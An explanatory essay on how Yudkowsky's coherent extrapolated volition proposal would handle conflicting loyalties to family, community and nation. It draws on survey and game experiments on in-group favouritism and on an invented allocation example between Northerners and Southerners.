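# How Coherent Extrapolated Volition Handles Conflicting Loyalties to Kin, Community and Nation

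## What coherent extrapolated volition is and why loyalty is a problem for it

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposed goal for an AI far more capable than any human. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, set it out in a 2004 essay for the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Roughly, the AI should do what people would agree on wanting if they knew more, reasoned better and had become more like the people they hope to be. Yudkowsky offered this as an alternative to having the AI obey people's current requests or follow a list of moral principles its programmers wrote in advance.

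Most people want things for their own children, neighbours or country that they want less, or not at all, for anybody else's. This partial loyalty gives more weight to the interests of one's own kin, community or nation, whereas impartiality gives equal interests equal weight, whoever has them. Partial loyalties are a problem for coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) because they conflict with one another, and CEV works only where people's wishes agree. How serious this problem is depends on the details of the procedure.

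### Volition and extrapolation

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, begins with an example of two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it is there, but it is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but in an ordinary sense he wants box B, and Yudkowsky uses "volition" to mean what Fred wants in this sense. A helper who knows the diamond is in box B but gives Fred box A does what he asked without helping him.

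Extrapolation is the step from the decision to the volition. In the diamond case the step is small enough to miss, because we only have to imagine which box Fred would pick if he knew one more fact. An entry on LessWrong, a discussion site that hosts much of the debate about CEV, describes a longer step, in which someone wants revenge on the Capulet family but could change their mind after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations over time. Yudkowsky gives a much more extreme case, in which Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence and the question is what he would want the code of a powerful AI to look like. Only years of education could enable Fred to answer, and different educations would lead him to different answers. Some of his present wishes still apply. He would not want an AI that turned the solar system into paperclips, even though he doesn't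 know what a paperclip is.

The AI would work from a detailed model of each person's mind. Yudkowsky calls the procedure that turns this model into a volition a "dynamic", and he admits that the middle of it is, for now, "something complicated". Calling a procedure a dynamic doesn't guarantee that its result reflects the person's volition, because the name would also fit a process that replaces the person with a potted plant and decodes the waving of its leaves.

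He also defines three quantities that bear on how far to trust an extrapolation, and warns that they are makeshift.

Spread is unpredictability. For example, there may be only a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow, depending on things nobody can compute. A young woman whose parents come from different countries might have a lot of spread in her national loyalty if it depends on where she happens to find work.

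Muddle is Yudkowsky's term for self-contradiction in what a person wants. His example is a person who would not want a banana if he got one but would complain if he didn't. An emigrant who longs for home while abroad and longs to leave as soon as he is back is muddled in the same way.

Distance measures how hard it would be to explain a volition to the person as he is now, and how firm the steps of the extrapolation were. At short distance, he would readily agree with the volition. At medium distance, he would need long education and argument before it seemed obvious. At long distance, he would find it incomprehensible. For a patriot who backs a tariff that will impoverish his country, the volition to drop the tariff is probably at short distance. A volition to care about all countries equally, if he has one, is much more distant, and he may well deny that it is his.

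Yudkowsky thinks human helpers should extrapolate a person's wishes only a short distance. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, they should accept his decision. Yudkowsky allows an AI to extrapolate further because he trusts neither humans' skill at extrapolating other people's wishes nor their motives for trying.

### The statement, clause by clause

Yudkowsky puts the whole proposal into one sentence, in what he calls "poetic terms", and then explains its parts. CEV is what we would wish if we

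- "knew more": Fred learns which box holds the diamond;
- "thought faster", which also covers thinking better: someone with an elaborate plan of ropes and sticks for reaching a banana would, after another week's thought, see and prefer a simple one;
- "were more the people we wished we were": the AI takes account of the traits that people would remove from themselves if they could;
- "had grown up farther together": the AI models people as they influence one another, and not as each would turn out alone in a padded cell.

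Four further clauses govern what the AI does with the results.

- "Where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges": if humanity's future choices are unpredictable, the AI keeps the options open.
- "Where our wishes cohere rather than interfere": it acts on strong, clear agreement that strong disagreement does not counter, which is different from taking a majority vote.
- "Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated": people have a say in which of their own desires count.
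- "Interpreted as we wish that interpreted": the procedure can rewrite or replace itself.

The clause about the people we wish we were has the most visible effect on human conflict. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to kill Steve and gives as his reason that Steve hurts others. A look inside Fred's mind reveals that he simply hates Steve and that the stated reason is a rationalisation. He also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody, a wish that would grow stronger over the years. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified at his earlier plan. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's volition, and he places that result at medium distance.

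### What standing the proposal has

The essay first appeared on the SL4 mailing list's wiki under the title *Collective Volition*. In June 2004 the Foresight Institute (2004), a nanotechnology organisation, carried Yudkowsky's announcement, in which he joked that if nobody objected before the Singularity, he would assume the whole species agreed. Eighteen months later, *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (Hibbard, 2005) still used the old name and complained that the theory discounted the politics of the period before such an AI exists.

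Yudkowsky called the essay obsolete in the essay itself. He had noticed, two days too late, that he was conflating what procedure the AI should start from with what sort of world people would enjoy living in afterwards. He meant CEV to answer only the first question. It is an "initial dynamic", a way of finding out what people want next, which might be a different AI, a legislature or a constitution.

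Yudkowsky then took back the rules he had just given for how much agreement the AI needs before it acts. He now treated them as possible features of the later world that might or might not belong in the starting procedure, because people who must compromise on every change may never get rid of compromise. This matters for loyalty because it leaves the essay least settled on what to do when people disagree. He added that he might scrap CEV altogether in 2005.

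Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an encyclopedia entry to which Yudkowsky was still adding remarks in 2023, restates CEV as the ideal thing to do with a superintelligence if people are extremely confident that they can align it on a complicated target. He does not expect anyone to have that confidence at the first attempt. The mission is open-ended, the goal involves recursion, and even a phrase like "know more" seems to involve value judgements. A project's first AI should therefore carry out some limited task, and CEV is what the project's members could agree beforehand to try with their second. The entry also reduces extrapolation to three directions (more knowledge, more arguments considered, better self-knowledge and self-control) and leaves out growing up together.

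The term is still used, often loosely. LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a reference page last edited in April 2026, quotes Yudkowsky correcting a common misreading. "Coherent" means that the AI acts only on the parts of people's extrapolated wishes that agree, not that all those wishes will agree. Others apply the phrase to a single person. In *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, Habryka (2026) asks what the Russian president would want if he were wiser, could learn any fact and no longer had to fight to keep power.

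### Four forms of loyalty

The case for CEV rests partly on the view that programmers should not favour their own friends. Yudkowsky argues on Arbital that extrapolating only the team's friends would mean "being jerks to everyone else", so the AI should extrapolate everyone. But everyone else has friends they may want to favour too. In the 2004 essay, Yudkowsky promises that the starting procedure will contain nothing about whether Germany or France gets Alsace-Lorraine, but the AI would still be extrapolating people who have opinions on such matters.

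To explain why people's volitions might agree despite their conflicts, Yudkowsky contrasts pairs of groups that hate each other, such as Israelis and Palestinians, Catholics and Protestants in Belfast, and India and Pakistan, with Gandhi and Martin Luther King, who loved everyone. He argues that the hatreds cancel out, while the wishes of people who love everyone add up. Most loyalty fits neither description. A mother who spends her savings on her son's operation rather than a stranger's wishes the stranger no harm, but she doesn't love everyone equally either.

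It helps to separate four attitudes that all go by the name of loyalty:

- Wanting one's own to do well. Habryka expects even a ruthless leader's idealised wishes to include this: in so far as he is a patriot, he would like his country to prosper. It makes no difference who brings the prosperity about.
- Wanting to be the one who helps them. A father may want to raise his daughter himself, and a machine that did it better would not give him what he wants. A commenter under Habryka's post pushed this to a sarcastic extreme, imagining people so fond of being helpful that their ideal world has to contain sufferers in need of them.
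- Holding that everyone may favour their own. This is a general principle with nobody's name in it. Someone with no family at all could believe it.
- Wanting another group to do badly. This is hostility, and it can exist without any benefit to one's own side.

One person can have all four at once. They need separate treatment because the reasoning about Fred and Steve fits hostility far better than the other three. Fred already thought that hatred was no reason to kill, so an AI that discounts his hatred is acting on his own view. Few parents think of love for their children as a fault they hope to outgrow. Some might come to think so after enough reflection, and the same reasoning would then apply to them, but Fred's case is no evidence that they would.

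### How people with the same aim can conflict

An aim is agent-relative if it refers back to the person who holds it. A standard example is "that my child does well". Two mothers can both have this aim, but if a hospital has one place left on a trial, each wants it for her own child. The aim "that the sickest child gets the place" is not agent-relative. People who share it can still disagree about which child is sickest, but a good enough doctor could settle the disagreement.

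Suppose Fred, in the diamond-box example, has a neighbour, and each man wants the diamond for his own daughter. Fred guesses that it is in box A and the neighbour guesses box B, so they have no dispute while both are ignorant. If we extrapolate what they would want if they knew where the diamond was, both ask for box B. Yudkowsky is right that more knowledge increases agreement when people differ because they have guessed differently about the facts, but here it reveals a conflict that Fred's mistake had hidden.

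The theory allows people to disagree even after extrapolation. LessWrong's account of extrapolated volition defines what is "right" for a particular person at a particular moment as the fixed result of extrapolating that person, so two people's results may not match. Yudkowsky accepts this on Arbital. He thinks it unlikely that every human being embodies the same implicit moral questions, so two people may each expect their extrapolated views to differ.

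Agent-relative aims don't have to conflict. If there is enough vaccine for both children, one policy satisfies both mothers. A commenter under the Arbital entry says that great wealth could remove the conflict between people who only want to live happy, normal lives, but that many people also have preferences about the world at large, and those compete for resources almost by necessity. National loyalty can involve both kinds of aim, because people may want their country to be prosperous, which every country can be, or to be the most powerful, which only one can be.

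### Ten people and 100 units

In an invented example, six Northerners and four Southerners have 100 units of a useful good to divide. All ten have the same needs, and each values a compatriot's gain more than an equal gain to a foreigner. To begin with, nobody wishes the other group harm.

| Division | Each Northerner gets | Each Southerner gets |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares per person (60 North, 40 South) | 10 | 10 |
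| Equal shares per nation (50 North, 50 South) | about 8.3 | 12.5 |
| Everything to the North | about 16.7 | 0 |
| Everything to the South | 0 | 25 |

Someone impartial between people would choose the top row. The second row is impartial between nations, but it leaves each Southerner with 50% more than each Northerner. The bottom two rows are what each side would ask for if it cared only about its own people.

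Each form of loyalty causes a different problem here. Plain favouritism is a dispute over shares, and it would ease if there were 1,000 units instead of 100. A Northerner who wants to provide for her compatriots herself would not be satisfied by any number of units delivered by a machine. All ten people could agree that everyone may favour their own and still be no closer to agreeing on how to divide the units. A hostile Northerner would gladly destroy 10 of the South's units even if the North gained nothing, and a larger stock would not reduce that hostility.

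If an AI applied CEV to these ten people, their favouritism could fade in extrapolation. If they were better informed and more like the people they wish to be, all ten might want everyone to get 10 units. The favouritism could instead survive in all ten and cancel out in aggregation, the step at which some rule turns many people's preferences into one choice. The two nations' opposing preferences would then produce the top row or something near it. With six Northerners and four Southerners, this is not guaranteed, since a simple majority vote would give the North everything. The favouritism could also persist in the output, as a lopsided division or as an arrangement that all ten accept, in which each nation has a guaranteed share that its members are free to spend on one another.

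## How strongly people favour their own before any extrapolation

An AI that extrapolated people's wishes would have to start from the wishes they have now. Economists and psychologists have studied these wishes by having people divide money between members of their own groups and outsiders. Their experiments show a lot about two of the four forms of loyalty: wanting one's own to do well and wanting another group to do badly. They show less about whether people think everyone may favour their own, and almost nothing about wanting to be the one who helps.

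### Dividing $1,000 between one's own and a stranger

The largest survey comes from Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2025). *Universalism* used the Gallup World Poll to question about 64,000 people in 60 countries, which hold 85% of the world's population. Interviewers, mostly by telephone, asked people to imagine that they had earned $1,000 (or a comparable sum in local currency) and had to divide all of it between two other people with the same standard of living. One was a member of a group the respondent belonged to, and the other was a random stranger from the respondent's country. Each respondent answered two of five versions, in which the group member was a relative, a friend, a neighbour, or someone of the same religion or ethnic background. Everyone then divided the money between a stranger from their own country and a stranger from anywhere in the world.

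Respondents could not keep any of the money and neither recipient was poorer than the other, so someone impartial would give each of them $500. On average, people gave about 63% to their own side. They split the money evenly in half of all decisions and gave everything to their own side in 15%. When each person's answers are taken together, about 27% of respondents split the money evenly, 6% always gave everything to their own side, 60% fell in between, and the remaining 7% gave slightly more to the more distant person.

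Family came first in 55 of the 60 countries, and friends came second in 42. Relatives received 22% more than people who merely shared the respondent's religion. People also favoured compatriots they had never met over foreigners, giving 62.5% to the compatriot and 37.5% to the foreigner in the average country.

Someone who favours their family over other compatriots doesn't necessarily favour compatriots over foreigners as strongly. The correlation between favouritism within the country and favouritism towards the country was only 0.32, where 1 means they always rise together. Western Europeans were unusually even-handed between compatriots and foreigners. People in East Asia, North Africa and the Middle East were more even-handed between groups within their country than between compatriots and foreigners.

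Across all the questions, the average share for the more distant person ranged from about 26% in China, India and Israel to 46% in Ethiopia. But nationality accounts for only 8.4% of the variation between individuals. Some of the remaining variation must be error, since people answer carelessly or misunderstand the question. Even so, an AI that extrapolated everyone's volition would have to deal with wide disagreement about loyalty within nations as well as between them.

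The money in the survey was imaginary, but Cappelen and colleagues cite earlier work in the United States in which people's answers to such questions closely tracked their choices with real money. A more serious problem is that in 11% of decisions, respondents gave less to their own side than to the outsider. Many of these look like mistakes, because among people who favoured the stranger in the survey, those who gave strangers the most were the least likely to have helped one in the past month. The researchers therefore reversed the answers of 6.8% of respondents. This changed 5.6% of decisions, so it raised the average share for people's own side by at most 5.6 percentage points, and that share would still be above 57% without the correction.

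### From a split to a care weight

In Cappelen and colleagues' simple model, a person's utility is her own wellbeing plus everyone else's, with each other person's wellbeing multiplied by her care weight for them. If a Northerner has a care weight of 0.2 for her compatriots, she would give up one unit of her own wellbeing to bring one of them more than five units.

To get from a split of money to a care weight, we need to know how money affects wellbeing. Suppose wellbeing rises with the logarithm of the money received, so that every doubling adds the same amount. The best way to divide a fixed sum between two people is then in proportion to their care weights:

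share for the compatriot = compatriot's weight ÷ (compatriot's weight + foreigner's weight)

A share of 62.5% means that the weights stand at 5 to 3. A foreigner therefore counts 0.6 times as much as a compatriot.

We can apply this to the six Northerners and four Southerners with 100 units to divide. If we ignore each person's special concern for herself, a Northerner who gives Southerners 0.6 times the weight she gives Northerners would want about 11.9 units for each Northerner and 7.1 for each Southerner. A Southerner with the same attitude would want about 13.2 for each Southerner and 7.9 for each Northerner. Both want more than the equal share of 10 units for each member of their own group, but neither comes close to wanting everything for that group.

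The figure of 0.6 depends heavily on the assumption about money. The same split of 62.5% to 37.5% gives very different weights under other assumptions:

| How money affects wellbeing | Foreigner's weight, if a compatriot's is 1 |
|---|---|
| Logarithm of the gift alone | 0.60 |
| Gift alone, but the value of an extra dollar falls to a quarter with each doubling | 0.36 |
| Logarithm of total money, when each recipient already has $1,000 | 0.85 |
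| Logarithm of total money, when each recipient already has $10,000 | 0.98 |

In the last row, both recipients already have $10,000, so an extra dollar is worth almost the same to either of them however the gift is divided. Even a slight preference for the compatriot is therefore enough to justify a lopsided split. I doubt many respondents thought about the recipients' savings, but their answers don't rule it out.

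Even with the right assumption about money, we could infer only the ratio between two care weights from the survey. Weights of 0.5 for compatriots and 0.3 for outsiders produce the same split as weights of 0.05 and 0.03, although the first person would make real sacrifices for her compatriots and the second would make hardly any. The average split also doesn't describe a typical respondent. Under the logarithmic assumption, an even split means that the outsider counts as much as a compatriot, and giving everything to one's own side means that the outsider counts for nothing. The figure of 0.6 is a useful example of moderate favouritism, but nobody has measured it as a fact about human nature.

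### Helping one's own side without harming the other

In the survey, giving money to a friend means withholding it from the stranger, so someone who loves the friend and someone who dislikes the stranger could give the same answer. Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv (2008), in *“In-Group Love” and “Out-Group Hate” as Motives for Individual Participation*, designed a game to separate the two motives. Each player belongs to one of two groups and can keep some money or pay it into either of two pools. Both pools help the player's own group equally, but one also takes money from the other group. A player who only wants to help their own group has no reason to choose the harmful pool.

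In *“Ingroup love” and “outgroup hate” in intergroup conflict between natural groups*, Weisel and Böhm (2015) found that contributions to the harmful pool were about 30% when it was the only way for players to help their own group, but fell to about 6% when players could also choose the harmless pool. Later experiments had similar results when groups played repeatedly, even if they had first gone through rounds in which they could only help themselves by harming the other side.

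But the groups in these experiments were artificial, and their members had no history with each other. So Weisel and Böhm recruited 395 fans of four German football clubs and placed them in groups of three. A player could keep €40 or give it up so that each member of the group, including the player, received €20. Giving the money to the harmful pool had the same effect but also took €20 from each of the three members of the opposing group.

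Of the fans who could choose either pool, 56% chose the harmless one and 23% the harmful one. The harmful choice was far more common than in the artificial groups, but rivalry between the clubs doesn't seem to explain it, because fans were no more likely to harm their club's bitterest rivals than to harm another group of their own club's fans. Some may have wanted to beat whoever they were playing, and others may have misunderstood the game.

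Rivalry did matter when fans chose whether to help the other side. In another version of the game, Weisel and Böhm replaced the harmful pool with one that gave €20 to each person on the other side, at no extra cost to the player or the player's group. Overall, 35% of fans still chose the pool that benefited only their own side, and this rose to 60% against their club's bitterest rivals. In the ten-person example, this would be like a Northerner refusing to let the South have 10 extra units that the North could not use.

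A second experiment used 1,550 students who supported one of Germany's four mainstream parties. They were less hostile to each other than the football fans were. Some of them, however, faced supporters of the National Democratic Party, a far-right party they saw as morally opposed to their own. About half of those who contributed when facing these opponents chose the harmful pool even though a harmless one was available. In the version where contributors could help these opponents for free, 85% chose not to.

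So most people would rather help their own side without hurting anyone, but many don't want an enemy to benefit, even when their own side would lose nothing. This complicates Yudkowsky's claim that love adds up while hatred cancels, because refusing to help an enemy may look like ordinary favouritism unless helping would take nothing from one's own side. It also limits what we can learn from Fred, who disapproved of his own hatred of Steve, because the students were most hostile towards people whose politics they considered immoral and may well have thought their hostility justified.

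### Giving to the locality, the nation and the world

People belong to a locality, a nation and the world at the same time, and a contribution to a larger group can also benefit the smaller ones inside it. In *Global social identity predicts cooperation at local, national, and global levels*, Grimalda, Buchan and Brewer (2023) report an experiment with this structure in Argentina, Iran, Italy, Russia, South Africa and the United States. They recruited about 200 adults in each country and gave them 10 tokens for each of three decisions. A token was worth about 50 US cents at local prices.

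The decision about the world offered three accounts:

- A token in the personal account stayed with the player.
- A token in the local account became two tokens, shared equally among four people from the player's area.
- A token in the world account became three tokens, shared equally among those four people and eight people from two other countries.

Someone who cared only about the four locals would choose the local account, which gives them two tokens in total for each token contributed. The world account gives them one and the foreigners two. A player who weighs her own interests the same as any other local's would prefer the world account if she counts a foreigner more than half as much as a local, so at the rough weight of 0.6 she would slightly prefer it. Players who put their own interests first would keep their tokens, since a contributor gets back only half a token from the local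 account and a quarter from the world account.

The other decisions offered a local account alone, or a local and a national account. Afterwards, participants rated how attached they felt to their community, their country and the world. In every country they felt least attached to the world, and everywhere except Russia they felt most attached to their country. Russians felt most attached to their community.

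Grimalda and colleagues found that people who identified more strongly with all of humanity also gave more to their neighbours. People with the strongest attachment to the world gave 1.77 tokens more to the world account than people with the weakest, after allowing for their attachment to locality and nation. They also gave 1.28 tokens more to the national account, and 1.34 more to the local account when it was the only shared one. Local attachment predicted no significant difference in any of these decisions. People who identified strongly with their nation gave less to the local account when it was the only shared one.

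These are correlations, and the pattern did not hold everywhere. In Russia, attachment to the world was not significantly related to giving to the world account. The participants also didn't know which other countries they were helping, so we can't tell from the experiment whether they would have helped a rival country. *National parochialism is widespread around the world* (Max Planck Institute for Research on Collective Goods, 2021) describes a study in 42 countries in which people generally preferred to cooperate with fellow citizens. A person can feel attached to humanity and still belong to a population that, on average, favours compatriots.

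### Whether people would keep these preferences on reflection

None of these researchers took people through years of learning and argument and then asked them again, so we cannot learn from their data whether people would still favour their own on reflection. We would need to know that to extrapolate their volition. A few of the results are indirectly relevant to this question.

Cappelen and colleagues asked half of their respondents how they would divide the money if they did what they thought was morally right. This group's average share for their own side was only 0.6 percentage points lower. We would expect a much larger drop if most people saw their favouritism as a weakness. Telling some respondents to assume that both recipients were equally good people also made no significant difference. It seems that many people think they ought to favour their own, while many others think they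 ought to treat everyone equally. But these are present opinions given over the telephone, and they may be no more considered than the preferences they support.

Education is an imperfect guide to what people would want if they knew more. In rich Western countries, graduates split the money more evenly than other people did. In poorer countries they favoured their own side more, and in rich countries outside the West there was no clear difference. These results don't show that learning more generally makes people more impartial. Life experience may also matter. Respondents with more experience of democracy were more even-handed, including when Cappelen and colleagues compared migrants living in the same country. But the democracy results are statistically significant only if the researchers reverse the answers they believed were mistakes.

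More knowledge could also reduce what people give to strangers. Grimalda and colleagues found that participants who identified strongly with the world expected others to contribute more to the world account than others did. Some of their generosity may have depended on this mistake, so if they learned the truth, they might give less to the world account while caring about foreigners as much as before.

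## Whether growing up farther together would make people impartial

An AI that followed CEV would extrapolate people's loyalties before acting on them. It would approximate an ideal that Yudkowsky describes as a series of upgrades to a real mind: adding new knowledge, having the person think for a year, and seeing what they believe after growing up for another fifty years. Whether a loyalty to kin, community or nation survives these changes depends on what sustains it.

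### Knowing more

Two of the six Northerners, Anna and Britta, want about 11.9 of the 100 units for each Northerner and 7.1 for each Southerner. Anna cares equally about all ten people but believes that Southerners get 0.6 times as much wellbeing from any gift as Northerners do. Britta doesn't believe this, but she cares 0.6 times as much about Southerners as about Northerners. Once they learn the facts, Anna wants 10 units for everyone, while Britta still wants 11.9 and 7.1.

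More knowledge therefore removes loyalties that rest on false beliefs about outsiders, such as the belief that they are planning an attack. It isn't clear how many people are like Anna. Cappelen and colleagues' results suggest that a low opinion of strangers' character is not the main cause of favouritism, but other false beliefs might matter more.

Some people refuse to learn, like Fred in one version of the diamond story. He won't consider that the diamond might be in box B or discuss what should happen if he is wrong, yet he would be indignant to find box A empty. Yudkowsky calls Fred's volition on this question muddled. A Northerner's volition is muddled in the same way if he rejects all evidence that Southerners are harmless but would be ashamed to find that he had starved harmless people. The AI can add the missing facts to its model of him, but it can't be as sure of what he wants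 as it could be with Anna.

### Thinking faster

Thinking faster includes thinking better, which exposes inconsistencies. Suppose a Northern minister gives contracts to his cousins and calls it family feeling, but calls it corruption when a Southern minister does the same. With more time to think, he would notice the double standard. He could then stop favouring his cousins or stop objecting to the Southerner. Either would make him consistent, but only the first would make him more impartial.

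Better thinking also makes people more effective at getting what they already want, including a larger share for their nation. A loyal Northerner with an extra week to think might design a reservoir that gives both nations more water and ends their quarrel, but she might also find a cleverer way to get the larger share for the North.

### Becoming more the people we wish we were

This clause keeps the killing of Steve out of Fred's volition, because Fred already disapproves of acting on hatred and would be horrified at his plan if he hated less. His hope of outgrowing hatred would also keep growing even after he learned that the "celestial being of pure energy" he imagines becoming is a myth.

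In a milder example from Arbital, someone campaigns to outlaw green shoes and believes he is doing it out of the goodness of his heart. If he could see a printout of his own emotions, he would find a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and he would change his mind. Much hostility towards foreigners could be like this, when the person who feels it mistakes it for public spirit.

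The mother who pays for her son's operation sees nothing wrong with favouring him. The philosopher Richard Arneson observes that most people think we are morally required to favour those near and dear to us. If she wants to change, it may be to become a more devoted mother.

She does resemble Fred in one way. If the AI modelled her with much less love for her son, she might well regret spending the money on him when strangers needed it more. But this proves very little, because people who lose a motive often stop approving of what they did from it. A commenter under *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation*, a LessWrong post, suggests two tests for whether to remove a heroin addict's craving: whether the person's past self would have wanted it gone, and whether the person would be glad afterwards to have lost it, with very little else changed. A mother's love could fail the second test as easily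 as the craving does, but it passes the first because she never wanted to be rid of it and already hopes to be the kind of person who loves her son.

Loyalty to a nation has weaker protection. Arneson says people often approve of favouring extended kin, neighbours and compatriots, but that it is controversial or unclear which of these relationships create obligations. Some people might therefore want to love their families as much as ever but feel uneasy about preferring compatriots to foreigners. For them, this clause would weaken national favouritism but not family favouritism. It would also preserve any hostility that people are proud of. For example, the German students who refused to help supporters of a far-right party may not have wanted to dislike them less.

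Yudkowsky uses "human" to mean what we are and "humane" to mean what we, being human, wish we were. For many people, being humane includes being a good son or a good neighbour, so a person can know more, think faster and become more humane while remaining partial.

### Two reasons for simulating people together

Such a person would become impartial only if other people changed her. Yudkowsky gives two reasons for including the phrase "had grown up farther together". The first is that people influence one another, so a model that left this out would be inaccurate. The second is that the AI should capture social forces "contributing to niceness". He does not name these forces, and they could make people nicer without making them impartial.

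The two reasons can require different simulations. In a realistic one, most people would spend the next fifty years among relatives, neighbours and compatriots, as they do now. Many would marry, have children and settle somewhere, which would give them more people to favour. A childless man of twenty may care equally about all the world's children, but by forty he may have two of his own and favour them. A simulation in which everyone got to know people from distant countries might make them nicer, but it would be less like the lives they were going to lead.

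Yudkowsky also thinks that humanity's moral ideas have improved greatly over the last few thousand years. He notes that people who are not very old can remember when black Americans rode in the back of the bus. He also imagines that American abolitionists from 1800 might be glad to see slavery gone in 2000, but that most of them would recoil from interracial marriage. These examples are good evidence that societies can outgrow contempt for other groups and extend rights to them, but weaker evidence that people would come to care about everyone equally, because those who gave up segregation still put their own children first.

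Equal concern is easily confused with a more modest attitude, which combines goodwill towards everyone with the belief that everyone may favour their own. Bernard Gert's definition of impartiality, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, helps to separate them. On this definition, a person is impartial in a particular respect, towards a particular group, if her actions in that respect don't depend on which members of the group gain or lose. A Northerner who lets all ten people favour their own is impartial in granting that permission, but she is not impartial in dividing the units if she then asks for 11.9 for each Northerner.

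### Getting to know outsiders

Perhaps people who grew up farther together would get to know outsiders and care more about them. A Northerner who had worked beside Southerners for years would probably care more about them than she does now. But she would also have spent those years with other Northerners, and might care more about them too. The division she wants depends on the ratio between her care weights, so the effect depends on how much each weight rises.

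| Change in a Northerner's care weights | For a Northerner | For a Southerner | Units she wants for each Northerner | Units she wants for each Southerner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.3 | 11.9 | 7.1 |
| Both double | 1.0 | 0.6 | 11.9 | 7.1 |
| Both rise by 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 11.3 | 8.1 |
| Only the weight for Southerners rises | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 | 10 |

If both weights double, she becomes much kinder and would sacrifice twice as much for a Southerner, but the division she wants doesn't change. Familiarity would produce equal concern only if it raised her concern for outsiders until it equaled her concern for her own people. Yudkowsky gives no evidence that it would.

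Familiarity also creates favourites. A Northerner who makes a Southern friend may come to prefer that friend to other Southerners, and to most Northerners. If she befriended all nine other people in the example, she could be impartial among them, but nobody can befriend eight billion people. The AI could model a version of her with room in her life for that many friends, but she might not recognise that version as herself.

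Familiarity also does not always produce goodwill. In Weisel and Böhm's experiment, the football fans were least willing to give free help to their club's bitterest rivals, even though those rivals were familiar to them.

### Having to justify oneself to outsiders

People who live together have to give each other reasons. If a Northerner tells a Southerner that each Northerner should get 11.9 units because Northerners matter more to her, the Southerner can answer that Southerners matter more to him. She needs a reason that he could accept too, and neither is likely to persuade the other by citing loyalty to their own nation.

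The demand for a reason that both sides can accept rules out one-sided favouritism. Both sides could accept equal shares for each person, but they could also accept letting everyone favour their own with whatever they have, since each side gains the same freedom.

Requiring general rules also doesn't settle how much each person should get. "Equal amounts for each person" and "equal amounts for each nation" are both general rules that name nobody. Southerners get more under the second, so they have a reason to find it more convincing. Even "members of larger nations should get more each" is a general rule, although every Southerner would see that it favors the larger nation.

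People can also learn to give acceptable reasons without changing what they want. In the discussion under the coherence-versus-extrapolation post, one commenter argues that social life makes people's behaviour converge quickly, while their values converge more slowly and with less control. A minister who must publish his reasons for every contract may stop hiring his cousins but still want to. The AI is supposed to extrapolate what people want, so better public behaviour alone would not make the result impartial. Over a long time it might, if people came to believe the reasons they first gave under pressure.

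### Choosing which influences to simulate

Yudkowsky does not think the AI has to simulate every social influence. It might leave some out as "not worth extrapolating", and he says it need not search for the most appealing trash-talk television. If it kept only the influences that make people care about outsiders, growing up together would probably make them more impartial, but whoever chose the influences would have decided that outcome in advance.

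Yudkowsky is aware of this danger. He considers having CEV extrapolate compassion but not hatred, but objects that somebody has to judge that compassion is good and hatred bad. He wants that judgement to come from the people whom the AI extrapolates, as part of their wish to be better, and he thinks that programmers who tamper with CEV to make it come out right may as well abandon it. If ordinary CEV turned out badly, he would let the programmers start again with a different population, such as people with an initial push towards altruism. He would allow no more than three tries, because he thinks programmers who needed more would have shown themselves to be incompetent.

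Letting people choose their own influences avoids rule by programmers, but they would have to choose with the values they have now. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about wisdom. The AI has to work out how you would define wisdom if you knew more and thought faster, and then how the slightly wiser person who results would define it, because it cannot start from the definition you would give if you were already wiser. In the same way, people loyal to a group would start from judgements shaped by that loyalty. Nearly everyone might agree to leave out lies and threats, but a Northerner who thinks lessons in Northern history make children generous would want to keep them, and a Southerner might call the same lessons propaganda.

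A rule against lies and threats does not assume impartiality, since someone who wants to stay partial could accept it. It doesn't guarantee impartiality either, because parents don't normally need lies or threats to teach their children to love their grandparents.

### Whether further extrapolation makes agreement harder

So far the worry has been that people might grow up together and still be partial. *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation* makes a stronger objection: "The more we extrapolate, the harder coherence becomes." It compares people with very different ideologies, among them a fundamentalist Christian, a Marxist and an extreme libertarian, at three levels of power:

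- In everyday life, their ideologies tell us little about whether they are polite or compassionate.
- When they vote, give to charity or use wealth or office, their ideologies tell us much more.
- If they had complete power to redesign the universe, their ideologies would matter most, and the paradise that each imagined would be hell for almost all the others.

The post calls everyday thinking "near" and thinking about distant ideals "far". Imagining the people we wish we were is far thinking, so extrapolating towards them would emphasise the ideals on which people differ most. The post concludes that growing up together merely obscures this difficulty.

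The objection that people who get along day to day may still disagree about the distant future applies well to national loyalty. Two patriots from rival countries can get along on a train but have incompatible ideas about which country should lead the world in a thousand years. The objection applies less well to family loyalty, which is often strongest in immediate situations. A woman who believes in theory that all children matter equally may still put her own child first when that child has a fever.

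The post's remedy is to reverse the steps by first finding the coherent volition of humanity as it is now, and only then extrapolating it. In the example, all ten people already want each Northerner to have at least 7.9 units and each Southerner at least 7.1. These amounts add up to about 76 of the 100 units, and an AI could start from this agreement.

But people can also agree on mistakes. If all ten believed that a neighbouring people, the Islanders, feel no pain, that belief would shape the common volition before anyone had learned better. The AI would also lose the individual minds it needs for extrapolation. A person can learn a fact or regret an old hatred, but it is hard to see what it would mean for a list of agreed points to grow up. The post does not explain how this second step would work.

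One reply in the discussion, apparently from Yudkowsky, questions whether extrapolation would emphasise far thinking at all. The AI would model how a fundamentalist would choose if he expected the same results from each action as the AI does, rather than tell him that God doesn't exist and model him screaming at it. This would mostly remove far thinking, except where it applied to concrete situations that people would live through. Asked whether this had always been the plan, the writer says he had not formulated the issue explicitly at the time and is still unsure how much weight to give people's stated decisions against their urges. Modelling choices this way answers the worry about ideology well, but it does less to make people impartial, because parents feel the pull of their own children most in concrete situations.

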